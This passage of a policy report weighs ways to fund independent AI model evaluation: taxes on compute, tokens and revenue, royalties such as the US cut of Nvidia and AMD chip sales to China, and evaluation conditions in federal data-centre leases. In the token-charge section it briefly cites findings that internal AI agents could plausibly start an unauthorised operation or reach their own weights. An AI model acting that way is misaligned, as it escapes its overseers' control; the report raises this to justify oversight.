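The link between training compute and danger is also weakening. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less training compute, so a fixed charge per FLOP would collect less from each new model of a given strength. Developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, for example by generating many solutions and picking the best, and a charge on training compute wouldn't cover that. In AISI's token experiments, the same models solved harder cyber tasks when they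 could use more tokens.

So far, developers have mostly used their efficiency gains to train larger models. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024. If that continued, a fixed charge per FLOP would raise 16 to 25 times as much from each frontier model after two years, so officials would have to keep cutting the rate. Training FLOP is better suited to deciding which companies should pay than how much. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because the lower one includes too many older models.

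### Charging for tokens

A token charge would cover much of the inference that a training charge misses. *Position* proposes adding a percentage to the bill for tokens. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that charges a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. Unlike with any of the hardware charges, a developer couldn't avoid this one by moving its data centre abroad, because the government would collect it where the customer uses the tokens.

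Different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the count also varies with the language. A flat fee per token would therefore charge some users more for the same text, so *Position* proposes separate rates for different model families.

Only the developer sees the whole process that generates the tokens, so it can misreport the count. *Position* would have the compute provider check the count from outside. If that failed, the provider would apply a rate based on average use, and if that failed too, it would inspect the model's internal workings. Where one company is both developer and provider, the proposal would impose the same duties on it, so it would be auditing itself. Customers' bills offer some protection, because a company that understated its tokens to the tax office would have to explain why it had billed for more.

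Tokens track public use of AI quite well, but a charge on their sale misses training and anything a developer does with its own models before release. Sastry and colleagues argue that risks may be more severe inside the company, where a poorly secured model could more easily reach private code and its own weights (the parameters that make up the model). METR also found that agents inside a company could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation. A fund financed only by a charge on token sales would collect nothing on a company's most dangerous model if the company used it only internally.

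### Why charging revenue favours firms that own their chips

Revenue is the easiest tax base to report. A data centre pays a percentage of what its customers pay it, and its accounts and contracts prove the amount. Faivre and Cen note that a percentage of the price also adjusts automatically for the quality of the compute, because customers pay more for better machines. But a company that uses its own chips has no rental receipts to tax. Faivre and Cen identify this as the main weakness of taxing compute purchases, because large firms can avoid the tax by building or operating their own data centres.

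Suppose two developers each use a billion accelerator-hours a year, about what 114,000 chips provide running nonstop. Renter Inc. buys its hours from a cloud company at an assumed $2 each, and Owner Inc. runs identical chips in its own data centre. The government charges 1 percent of rental receipts. Renter's cloud company receives $2 billion and owes $20 million, which it may add to Renter's bill. Owner owes nothing, although it has trained and run just as much AI.

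If the government needs $40 million from this industry, it has to double the rate, and all of the money still comes from Renter's side. Renter could then save up to $40 million a year by merging with its cloud company. The charge would push the industry toward a few large, integrated companies, and each merger would shrink the charge's base.

One remedy is to impute a value to Owner's use, so that the tax office bills Owner as if it had rented the hours to itself. At $2 an hour, Owner would also owe $20 million. Owner would have a strong incentive to argue for a lower price. If it persuaded officials to use its own cost of $1 an hour, its bill would fall to $10 million. The dispute would be hardest to settle for custom chips that nobody rents out, because they have no market price.

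A fee of 2 cents per accelerator-hour avoids the argument over what the hours are worth, since each company's use raises $20 million regardless. Faivre and Cen similarly conclude that a tax covering internal use makes sense only if officials charge by the unit. But officials have to measure the hours at Owner's site without a customer's bill to check them against. They would probably need to compare Owner's logs with its chip purchases and electricity use.

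### The economists' objection to taxing compute

The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) are wary of compute taxes in general. In their framework, AI hardware is reproducible capital, which firms can keep building as long as the returns are attractive. A tax on the ordinary return makes them build less. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore use compute taxes mainly in a distant future where AI systems own much of the economy and consume little that a government could tax. Until then, they prefer to tax AI services when people consume them, and a token tax can do that. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, according to a note on *Public finance in the age of AI*, which adds that Anthropic had no input into the analysis.)

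Their token tax would exempt business customers, as a value-added tax effectively does. The exemption rests on a result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that a government raising revenue should avoid distorting how firms produce things. *Position* adopts the same exemption. It makes sense for financing a welfare state but is poorly suited to funding evaluation, because companies that use AI agents for software or laboratory work would pay nothing. Making the charge follow the risk requires giving up some economic efficiency.

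Korinek and Lockwood ask how to finance governments as income from taxing wages disappears, and $500 million is trivial on that scale. By the usual approximation, the efficiency lost to a tax rises with the square of its rate, so a 1 percent charge causes about a hundredth of the loss of a 10 percent charge. Korinek and Lockwood's objection therefore supports keeping the rate low but is a weak reason to rule out the charge.

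Korinek and Lockwood's paper also gives some support for charging for compute. If chip producers earn monopoly profits, a tax on those profits raises money efficiently. They also consider a government that can't distinguish the ordinary return on capital from the income of something in truly fixed supply, such as land. If that government can't tax consumption as much as it would like, it should tax the combined income at a higher rate than it would tax capital income alone. The price of scarce compute may combine the two in this way. But they warn against confusing fixed supply with capital that is scarce only in the short run, and chips seem to be scarce only in the short run, since manufacturers can eventually build more factories.

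### How much money each base could raise

Published totals rarely match what a government could charge. A chip designer's reported sales cover customers worldwide, and a developer's reported revenue may combine subscriptions with sales of tokens. These figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

For chips, the nearest figure comes from Koivula and Tlaie's proposal. A 0.05 percent contribution would yield $10 million to $50 million from each leading company, which implies that each spends $20 billion to $100 billion a year on general-purpose AI, including buildings. If one company spent $100 billion, 0.5 percent of that would cover the whole reference budget.

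Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that around 140 data centres worldwide had capacities above 100 megawatts in 2023. Together they had at least 14,000 megawatts, so a charge of about $36,000 per megawatt of capacity would have raised $500 million. No single government could have collected all of it, and many of those sites did little AI work. The industry has grown a great deal since then.

Erben and colleagues mention that Meta announced the acquisition of 350,000 H100s. If those chips ran all year, they would provide about 3.1 billion accelerator-hours, and a fee of 5 cents an hour would raise about $153 million. Raising the full $500 million at that fee would require 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million chips running all year.

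Training runs have the clearest price. Erben and colleagues use a 2024 estimate of roughly $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and note that computation gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year. At the 2024 price, ten developers that each trained one model with 10²⁷ FLOP would spend a total of $7 billion, and a charge of about 7 percent would raise $500 million. If the runs were ten times smaller, raising the same amount would take a charge of about 71 percent. The final training run is a small part of what developers spend on compute.

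This report has no comparable total for token sales or data-centre revenue. At the $5 per million tokens assumed for the evaluation budget, $50 billion of sales would be 10 quadrillion tokens. A government would need companies' accounts to know how much of either a charge could cover.

### A combination of two measures

Accelerator-hours, weighted by chip speed, are the best of the six bases for this purpose. They cover owned and rented chips, include both training and inference, and do not require a market price. Their main fault is that hospitals and universities would be charged along with frontier developers, but a training threshold can correct this. A company would become liable once it had trained a model with more than, say, 10²⁶ FLOP, and would then pay for all its accelerator-hours. Officials would need to know only whether the company had passed the threshold, so an error of a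 factor of two in estimating its training compute would seldom matter.

The developer would owe the charge, and cloud companies would collect it from developers that rent computing power, much as shops collect sales tax. Faivre and Cen make the same distinction between the party that owes a tax and the party that sends in the money. A company just below the threshold would pay nothing, so it would have a reason to stay there or to under-report. A developer could also avoid the charge by moving its computing abroad, unless the law covered hours used in other countries and officials there helped to check them.

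| Base | Who hands over the money | What proves the amount | Main ways to avoid it | How well it follows the risk | Size or yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Seller or importer | Invoices, customs declarations | Rent chips abroad; design chips in-house if the law covers only sales | Poorly: one payment, whatever the chips do later | $20bn–$100bn a year per leading company, including buildings |
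| Installed megawatts | Data-centre operator | Power contracts, permits | Build abroad; split sites | Poorly: includes ordinary computing | $36,000 per megawatt on large sites worldwide in 2023: $500m |
| Accelerator-hours | Data-centre operator, including developers that own chips | Usage logs, cloud bills, chip counts | Move work abroad; use faster chips if the fee ignores speed | Fairly well: covers training and inference, but also harmless uses | 5 cents an hour on 350,000 chips: $153m a year |
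| Training FLOP | Developer | Hardware logs; model size and training tokens | Exploit the definition of training; shift work to inference | Fairly well at first, less as algorithms improve | $7m per 10²⁵ FLOP at 2024 prices |
| Tokens generated | Company that sells the tokens | Customer bills, outside audits | Under-report; keep the model in-house | Well for public use, not at all for internal use | $50bn of sales needed at 1 percent |
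| Data-centre revenue | Data-centre operator | Accounts, rental contracts | Own the chips; merge with the supplier | Poorly: misses developers' use of their own chips | $50bn of receipts needed at 1 percent |

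## Royalties: a share of revenue or of computing time

Officials would count accelerator-hours as the base for the charge, but a government also needs a legal ground for claiming a share. A royalty provides one because the payer gets a right in return, just as oil and mining companies pay royalties for the right to extract a state's minerals.

### How a mineral royalty works

Suppose a state owns the oil under a stretch of land and lets a company drill there for a royalty of 10 percent. The company owes no royalty until oil leaves the site, where a meter records the volume. If the company sells a million barrels in a year at $70 each, it owes $7 million. It reports its volumes and prices to the state, whose auditors compare them with the meter readings, the pipeline's receipts and the sales contracts.

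Prices cause more disputes than volumes. A company that sold the oil to its own refinery for $50 a barrel would cut its royalty to $5 million, so the rules need to use a market price when the buyer and seller belong to the same group. Any compute royalty based on revenue has the same problem when a developer runs its own data centre.

Most of these steps have an equivalent for compute. Payment could be due for each hour a chip runs, with the operator's usage logs replacing the meter and customers' bills replacing the sales contracts.

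### Finding a right to grant

The analogy with oil royalties fails because no public owner holds chips by default. A state that owns oil can grant the right to extract it before anyone drills. Nvidia designs accelerators, TSMC makes them and a cloud company buys them, and none of them needs a licence from a public owner of compute. A legislature that demanded 0.5 percent of a private data centre's output would be imposing a levy, even if it called the charge a royalty.

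Oil also runs out, so a royalty compensates the owner for a barrel it can never sell again. Running a chip for an hour doesn't use up any public stock of compute.

A true royalty therefore has to be based on a right that the government does control, such as the use of public land or permission to export. A royalty-like share of revenue can also be created by contract, as Nvidia has done with some smaller cloud companies (Nvidia, 2026). They buy its equipment, and Nvidia commits to renting the capacity, typically for six years. The cloud companies can take the capacity back whenever other customers will pay more, and Nvidia may then receive a share of that revenue. Its commitments came to $36 billion in July 2026. A government could ask for a similar share in return for a similar guarantee, but it would be risking public money.

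### The US government's share of chip sales to China

The closest real case is a payment for permission to export. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, AMD Reach Deal to Give US a Cut* (2025). The deal covered Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. President Trump first wanted 20 percent, according to McKay's *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue*. The *Financial Times*, quoted in Reason's *U.S. Revenue Grab on Chip Exports Raises Legal, Economic Alarms* (2025), said that no US company had previously agreed to pay part of its revenue for export licences.

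This was in substance a royalty, since the government controlled the right to export and took a percentage of the sales. But the parties announced it before working out how to collect it. Tom's Hardware reported that the White House was still deciding days later how the arrangement would work and whether it was legal.

McKay estimated that the royalty could yield more than $1 billion a quarter if sales returned to their earlier level, but they stayed far below it. Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20s under the new licences, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report for the year to January 2026. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 revenue from China in the last quarter of 2025. Fifteen percent of those sums is about $9 million and $59 million respectively. AMD's chief executive said the company was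 prepared to pay, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. There seems to be no public record of what either company paid or where any money went.

In December 2025 Trump announced a new arrangement for a better Nvidia chip, the H200, which changed both the rate, to 25 percent, and the legal form of the payment. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains how two measures work together. A presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026 put a 25 percent import tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. A Commerce Department rule issued the next day made export licences for China possible, provided a US laboratory tests the chips first. The chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to pass through US customs to be tested, and the tariff is due when they do. Customs officers can count the chips and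 check their declared value, which makes this payment much easier to audit than a share of sales in China.

Sales also depended on Beijing's approval. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China approved the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026, and that most of the chips each company could buy under US licences had to stay outside the mainland. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter, according to a Reuters report cited in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026).

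The income was correspondingly erratic. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, licensed H200 shipments made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue. In the next quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. It then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive confirmed the halt on 17 November without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

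A 25 percent charge on the whole $2.4 billion would have raised $600 million for the government. The real figure may well be lower, because the tariff applies to the chips' value at import and Nvidia has not said how much of the revenue came from H200s. Still, a fund that depended on this tariff could have received more than the $500 million reference budget in one quarter and nothing in the next. Evaluators had no claim on the tariff revenue. Customs duties ordinarily go into the Treasury's general fund, and the Congressional Research Service mentions no rule that reserves this money for a particular purpose.

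### The legal dispute

The best-known objection comes from the Export Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids any tax or duty on exported goods. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has applied the clause to taxes on export shipping documents and on insurance for exported cargo, but the Court has allowed general taxes that exporters also pay, such as the corporate income tax.

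The 2025 deal was easy to challenge as an export tax because it took a share of export sales. The 2026 tariff is harder to classify. Its defenders can point out that companies pay it on import, that it might also apply to some chips for domestic use, and that it would not apply to chips made in the United States and sold to China. Its critics can answer that most of the chips would never enter the country without the compulsory test, so the government is taxing goods already on their way abroad. The Congressional Research Service considers the outcome uncertain.

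The government may charge exporters a user fee for services it provides, but the fee has to match their use of those services. A fee set as a percentage of the goods' value is less likely to meet that requirement. Earmarking the money for AI evaluation would probably not help, because exporters would be paying for a service provided mainly to AI developers.

Two statutes raise further problems. The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence, and no court appears to have interpreted that phrase. The tariff relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that this power includes charging licence fees. But the proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and many other uses, which suggests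 that it is meant to collect money on sales to China rather than to change what the country imports. Supporters reply that a company can escape the tariff by making its chips in the United States, as the government wants.

These questions may never reach a judge. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, since they could lose their licences if they won, and it is unclear who else could sue. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, but only to see company records. Congress could amend either statute, but it could not authorise a payment that violates the Export Clause. A royalty on compute used inside the United States would avoid the clause, provided the government had some other right to offer in exchange.

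### Paying in accelerator-hours

An oil-producing state can take its share as barrels instead of money. Similarly, a data centre could pay its royalty in accelerator-hours, which the fund's administrator would pass on to evaluators.

Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas where OpenAI rents compute from Oracle, gives an idea of the quantities. It will hold a reported 400,000 GPUs when complete, according to Valenti (2026), in *The Intelligence Dividend*. If they ran all year, they would provide:

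400,000 × 8,760 = 3.504 billion accelerator-hours

A royalty of 0.5 percent would be 17.52 million GPU-hours. The operator could deliver that as 2,000 GPUs for a year or as the entire campus for just under 44 hours. At the $2 an hour rental price assumed earlier for Renter and Owner, those hours are worth about $35 million. Prices vary with the chip and the length of the contract, and $2 may be low for the newest chips. At $4, the same hours would be worth $70 million. Raising the full $500 million at $2 an hour would take about 14 campuses of this size.

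The alternatives to a share of computing time are a cash royalty of 0.5 percent of the hours' market value and a fixed fee of 1 cent per hour. All three are worth the same when an hour sells for $2, but a change in price affects them differently.

| Rental price | Royalty in kind | Cash royalty of 0.5 percent | Fixed fee of 1 cent an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 17.5m hours | $17.5m, enough for 17.5m hours | $35m, enough for 35m hours |
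| $2 | 17.5m hours | $35m, enough for 17.5m hours | $35m, enough for 17.5m hours |
| $4 | 17.5m hours | $70m, enough for 17.5m hours | $35m, enough for 8.8m hours |

A cash royalty would thus protect an evaluator that wanted only compute as well as a royalty paid in computing time would, as long as the evaluator could find someone willing to rent to it. In a shortage, it might not. Nvidia says its supply is constrained and that even AI clouds and model makers struggle to secure long-term contracts for infrastructure. A nonprofit with money but no contract could have to wait behind other customers, whereas a royalty paid in computing time would reserve capacity for it.

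Evaluators spend most of their money on things other than compute, however. In the high case of the worked budget, compute accounts for about $90 million of the $500 million, including its share of the reserve. Evaluators can't pay salaries with computing hours, and they can't save unused hours for later. The administrator could sell spare hours, but its income would then fall with the rental price, just as it would under a cash royalty.

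The contract would also need to make the hours usable by specifying the type of chip, how many must be available together, the notice period, and the storage and security that come with them. Otherwise, an operator could meet its obligation with its oldest chips, at weekends, a few machines at a time. Evaluators still couldn't run a closed model on good hardware unless the developer agreed to install it there, so a royalty in tokens would be more useful for testing those models. METR already gets free tokens as a favour, and a legal right to them would give it one less reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

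Evaluators have more choice of supplier if the royalty is paid in cash. If it were paid in computing time at Abilene, an evaluator testing an OpenAI model would be using machines that Oracle supplies to OpenAI, and the operator might be able to see which tests were running. The administrator could reduce this risk by collecting computing time from several operators and sending each evaluator to one that doesn't serve the developer under test. Close dealings with suppliers can also compromise the officials who collect the royalty. The US Interior Department used to take some oil and gas royalties in kind, but began closing the programme in 2009 after its inspector general found that staff had accepted gifts from oil companies.

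A sensible compromise is to let the administrator decide each year how much to take in hours and how much in cash. Operators should not have that choice if the law fixes the cash value in advance. If the law set it at $2 an hour and the market price fell to $1, Abilene's operator would hand over hours worth $17.5 million. If the price rose to $4, it would pay $35 million in cash instead of giving up hours worth $70 million.

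### Royalty proposals for AI

In mid-2026, two writers each published a sketch of a scheme that would give the public a share of AI's proceeds. Neither scheme was intended to pay for safety evaluation.

To address the problem of the missing public owner, Vincent (2026) argues that capable AI systems depend on a data commons, made up of the public's writing, code and online activity, and that companies should pay to use it. Tax authorities would presume that a fixed share of a system's rents came from the commons, and the company could lower its bill by proving that it used licensed data. In his example, a system earns $10 billion in rents a year and the presumed share is 50 percent, so the taxable base is $5 billion. If the company can account for half of the relevant data, the base falls to $2.5 billion.

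The revenue would go to national wealth funds or a global one. Independent AI auditors would check the companies' evidence and get support to hire staff, so some money might reach evaluators indirectly. But the auditors' findings would decide how much tax a company owed, which would give companies a strong new reason to influence them. Vincent warns that the scheme fails if the companies capture the auditors. The claim to ownership is also an argument for paying the people who made the data, so spending the money on evaluators would need a separate justification. Vincent would prefer not to tax compute at all, because of economists' worries about investment.

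Valenti proposes charging data centres above roughly 25 megawatts that mainly hold accelerators $2 to $5 per megawatt-hour of electricity. Operators would send in the money, using the utility's meter readings as proof of the amount. At the lower rate, Abilene would owe $18 million to $20 million a year, or about half a cent per GPU-hour, which is half as much as in the example of payment in kind. Valenti calls this a royalty but concedes that it is a tax, and since the operator receives no right in return, it is closer to a levy. He also wants a share of any company's annual profits above about $275 billion, a level that he says no company has come near.

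Valenti would put the money into a fund that pays every citizen an equal dividend. He argues that politicians quietly redirect funds set aside for abstract purposes, while voters defend cheques they receive themselves, which counts against earmarking the money for evaluation. His main evidence is Alaska, whose oil fund has paid residents a dividend since 1982. One state's experience can't establish a general rule, but the worry is reasonable, because few voters would notice if evaluators lost their income. An evaluation fund couldn't win the same support by sending out its own cheques, since $500 million shared among all Americans comes to about $1.50 each. It could instead take a fixed share of a larger dividend fund. Valenti estimates that the electricity charge would raise $1 billion to $5 billion a year worldwide by the end of the decade, so that share would have to be between a tenth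 and a half of the total.

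## Leases: rent and conditions for land, power and public computing

Unlike a tax, which raises only money, a lease can also set conditions. When a company wants a federal site for a data centre, a connection to a crowded electricity grid or time on a public supercomputer, the public body in charge can ask for independent evaluation of the company's models as well as rent.

A company can turn down a lease, unlike a tax, so a government can't get more in rent and costly conditions combined than the site is worth to the company compared with its best private alternative. If a federal site would save a developer $50 million a year, the developer will go elsewhere rather than accept terms that cost it $60 million a year.

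Electricity accounts for much of that advantage. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* compares 12 sites offered by the Department of War with 17 belonging to the Department of Energy, and finds that almost none has enough existing generation for a gigawatt-scale data centre. At that scale, the energy infrastructure costs about as much as the data centre. A government therefore has little bargaining power if it offers only land, but can ask for much more if it also offers power and quick permits.

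### What the 2025 order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January 2025. The order required the defence and energy secretaries each to look for at least three federal sites where private companies could build frontier AI data centres. The companies would own the buildings and pay all the costs, including fair market value for use of the land.

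The order also required the secretaries to put an evaluation condition in the leases. Any company that owned or operated one of the data centres would have to sign a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI) to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of national-security and other significant risks. The memorandum would cover every model developed, acquired, modified, run or stored at the site, including models trained elsewhere.

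The condition was broad, but it didn't set the number of tests, the level of access, who would pay, or what would happen if a model did badly. The secretaries could also leave out a term they thought inconsistent with national defence or the public interest. Memoranda of understanding are often not legally binding, so a lot would have depended on the wording. Even a well-drafted memorandum would have given a government institute access to models but no income.

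### What changed, and what companies have signed

In April 2025, while Biden's order was still formally in force, the Department of Energy (DOE) asked companies for their views on building at 16 of its sites. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) cites President Trump's AI policy instead of Biden's order. The section on possible lease terms covers costs, liabilities and payment in kind, but not evaluation. DOE did ask whether operators could share computing time with its researchers or local universities.

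Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025, just over six months after Biden signed it. The replacement, the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), still offers federal land for data centres and directs the defence secretary to lease sites competitively, but it contains no evaluation condition.

DOE then began asking for bids. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the department wanted rent at Idaho National Laboratory mainly in cash but let applicants propose in-kind contributions, which could include computing resources. The lease would cover planning, construction and at least ten years of operation. At Oak Ridge, DOE would judge proposals on technological readiness, financial viability and plans for obtaining permits, according to its *U.S. Energy Department Seeks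 Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*.

The sites have reached very different stages.

| Site | Latest reported stage | Published terms or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Company has leased about 189 acres, as the first part of a phased lease | Developer to build power plants and transmission lines and help fund the site's clean-up |
| Paducah, Kentucky | DOE has selected a developer | 1.8-gigawatt campus with new gas plants and batteries, due in 2031 |
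| Savannah River, South Carolina | DOE has selected a company to negotiate with | 1-gigawatt data centre with its own power supply |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | DOE has turned down the proposals for now | None |
| Idaho National Laboratory | DOE invited applications by November 2025 | Rent mainly in cash; at least ten years of operation |

Portsmouth is the furthest along. In an April 2026 notice, the Department of Energy (2026) states that Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC "has leased" the land for AI and cloud data centres. The developer is SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes plans for 10 gigawatts of new generation and $4.2 billion of spending on transmission lines. Its *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) adds the commitment to help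 pay for the clean-up.

The Department of Energy (DOE) has named the investment firm Brookfield as the developer at Paducah (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). Brookfield was still discussing who would use the space, according to WTOP News (*Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data*, 2026). DOE's nuclear security agency chose the contractor Amentum for Savannah River, but the selection is not a final lease award (NNSA, 2026).

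The announcements for Portsmouth and Paducah give no figure for rent and no condition about testing models. The Portsmouth lease could contain terms that DOE hasn't publicised. But DOE issued its Idaho solicitation after Trump had revoked Biden's order, and the Portsmouth lease followed that, so probably no signed lease has included the evaluation condition.

OpenAI will use the Portsmouth campus, but it rents from SB Energy, not from the government. (The rental lasts 10 years according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026), and 20 according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026).) SB Energy can't let an evaluator test OpenAI's models unless OpenAI agrees, so an evaluation condition in a federal lease would have to require the data center developer to put the same terms in its contract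 with every tenant.

### Auctions and conditional awards

A government can choose its tenant in two ways. In an auction, it publishes the lease with all its conditions and accepts the highest bid. In a conditional award, officials compare proposals on several criteria and choose the best. Biden's order used conditional awards, with many criteria, including security, financing, labour standards and the effect on competition. DOE has also judged proposals on their merits and then negotiated the terms.

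An auction makes it easier to see what a condition costs. Suppose three companies want a public site. After accounting for their other costs, Alpha would pay up to $60 million a year for it, Beta up to $50 million and Gamma up to $40 million. The government raises the rent until only one bidder is left. Beta drops out at $50 million, so Alpha wins at about that rent, which is $10 million a year less than the most it would have paid.

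Now suppose the lease also requires evaluations that would cost any tenant $8 million a year in staff time, computing and delays. Each company subtracts $8 million from the most it will pay in rent. Beta drops out at $42 million, and Alpha wins at that price. Alpha still pays $50 million in total, with $42 million going to rent and $8 million to the evaluations. The government receives $8 million less in rent, so the public bears the full cost of the evaluations.

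The result changes if compliance costs some bidders more than others.

| Annual cost of the condition | Most that Alpha will bid | Most that Beta will bid | Winner | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60m | $50m | Alpha | $50m |
| $8m for every company | $52m | $42m | Alpha | $42m |
| $8m for Alpha, $3m for Beta | $52m | $47m | Alpha | $47m |
| $12m for Alpha, $1m for Beta | $48m | $49m | Beta | $48m |

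In the third row, rent falls by only $3 million because Beta's bid sets the price, and Alpha absorbs the other $5 million. In the fourth row, Alpha loses the site to a company that can satisfy evaluators more cheaply.

Because conditions reduce the rent, the government should choose them carefully. If it could hire evaluators to do the same work for $5 million, it would be better off collecting $50 million in rent and paying them from it, which would leave $45 million instead of $42 million. But only the developer can grant access to a closed model. Access may cost the developer little and be worth a great deal to evaluators, so it makes sense to require access as a condition and pay evaluators' salaries from earmarked rent.

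The example assumes that companies bid independently and that at least two of them want the site. With one bidder and no minimum price, the rent could fall close to zero. Auctions also work badly when the condition is hard to specify in advance. A company that promises to "cooperate with evaluators" and then delays every request could outbid one that intends to comply.

Officials making a conditional award can consider a company's record and the quality of its evaluation plan. They can also favour a company for bad reasons, and once they've chosen one, it has less reason to offer good terms. The cost of the condition is also harder to see, because no bid reveals it. To estimate that cost, officials could ask every applicant for two rents, one with the evaluation condition and one without. Biden's order already required officials to do something similar, by taking payments in kind into account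 when calculating what a lease cost the company.

### Conditions on computing time and chips

Governments that own or fund supercomputers can also attach conditions to their use. When the British government asked for evidence on its future computing needs in 2022, Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, recommended that if Britain created a fund to give researchers compute, larger allocations should come with stricter reviews of how responsibly they would use it. For example, a university might only have to fill in a form to get a thousand accelerator-hours, but have to submit a risk assessment and agree to outside tests to get a million. Heim and Anderljung argued that officials have to ration compute anyway, and that a model's risks and benefits tend to grow with the compute used to train it.

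Heim and Anderljung also wanted the fund to host trained models and let outsiders query them through an interface without receiving copies, which could help evaluators directly. But tiered access has little influence on frontier developers, because they don't depend on public machines. Heim and Anderljung noted that every system to set a new record for training compute since 2016 had come from a private laboratory.

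*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) instead proposes letting a company accumulate enough privately made advanced chips for a frontier training run only if it joins a regulatory scheme. The company would have to notify the government before large training runs, protect its models from theft, accept audits of its data centres and share safety test results. Over time, independent bodies would test the models too, and regulators could use the results to decide whether to allow a release. Belfield would also bar countries without a certified regulatory regime from importing advanced chips.

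This would reach developers on private land, which a federal site lease can't do. But governments don't own the chips, so they would need a law forbidding companies from accumulating them without permission. That would be closer to a licensing system than a rental agreement. Belfield expects it to cover only five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because few others can afford frontier training. He acknowledges that the case for it would be much weaker if developers learned to train with far less compute or to spread training across many sites.

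The threat to withhold chips is also weaker once a company has them. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes hardware that could solve this problem, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Each accelerator would sit in a tamper-proof case with a secure processor that controls all the information going in and out. The secure processor could refuse to run computations above a certain size unless the owner held an unexpired licence. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the accelerator.

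The owner might have to install new rules about every three months to keep the chip working. A government could use the same system to require a developer to pay a charge or pass an evaluation to renew its licence, though Petrie and colleagues designed it mainly to enforce international agreements. In effect, the developer would own the chip but rent the right to use it for frontier training. Smaller users could operate without a licence if their computations stayed below the limit.

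Such a short lease would give regulators a lot of power. A developer that had borrowed billions for a data centre could lose the use of it after a dispute over one test, and lenders would probably charge more because of that risk. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to sign any new rules, so that no single government could impose them. They also suggest letting owners return to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together.

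None of this is ready for use. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but they don't know how secure it would be or how much it would reduce performance, and they expect development to take several years. They describe a prototype that would cost less than $5,000 per unit but wouldn't meet all of their security requirements. Chips already in data centres would lack the new hardware, so the scheme would cover the industry's computing power only gradually.

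### Private land and changes of government

Companies can already avoid federal leases by building on private land, sometimes next to a federal site. SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a filing with the federal permitting council, describes a 10-gigawatt complex on about 2,700 acres of private land beside DOE's site. The 189 acres of federal land leased so far are about 7 percent of the combined area. If the federal lease covered only models on federal land, OpenAI could put the models it didn't want tested in the buildings on the private land.

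The government could instead require access to every model on the campus in return for leasing any part of it. Whether the developer would agree depends on how much it needs the federal part. At Portsmouth, the developer may not need that part much, and it could move the whole project onto private land if the government demanded too much.

Public bodies often control other things that a company on private land needs. The Paducah project can't go ahead with its planned electricity supply until Kentucky's utility regulator approves the power agreement. A condition on grid connections would reach many more companies than one on federal land. But utility regulators have a legal duty to protect customers and the grid, and a legislature would probably have to authorize them to require AI evaluations. Some developers could also avoid the condition by generating all their own electricity.

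A public body can also offer tax exemptions in return for payments. In draft terms dated 18 November 2026, Pike County (2026), where the Portsmouth campus stands, proposes to exempt each data-centre building from property tax for 15 years. In return, the company would pay $1.5 billion if it built all 17 planned buildings. Once all the buildings were running, the payments would be about $92 million a year, nearly a fifth of the $500 million reference budget for evaluation. The county wants the money for schools and local services. The net gain to the public would be smaller than the payments because the county would give up property tax. The company hasn't yet accepted these terms.

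A change of government can undo conditions even where companies can't avoid them. Biden set his evaluation condition by executive order, so his successor needed only a signature to remove it. A signed lease is harder to cancel because the company has contractual rights. But those rights do little to protect an evaluation condition, since a company has no reason to complain if a new government stops enforcing a condition that costs it money.

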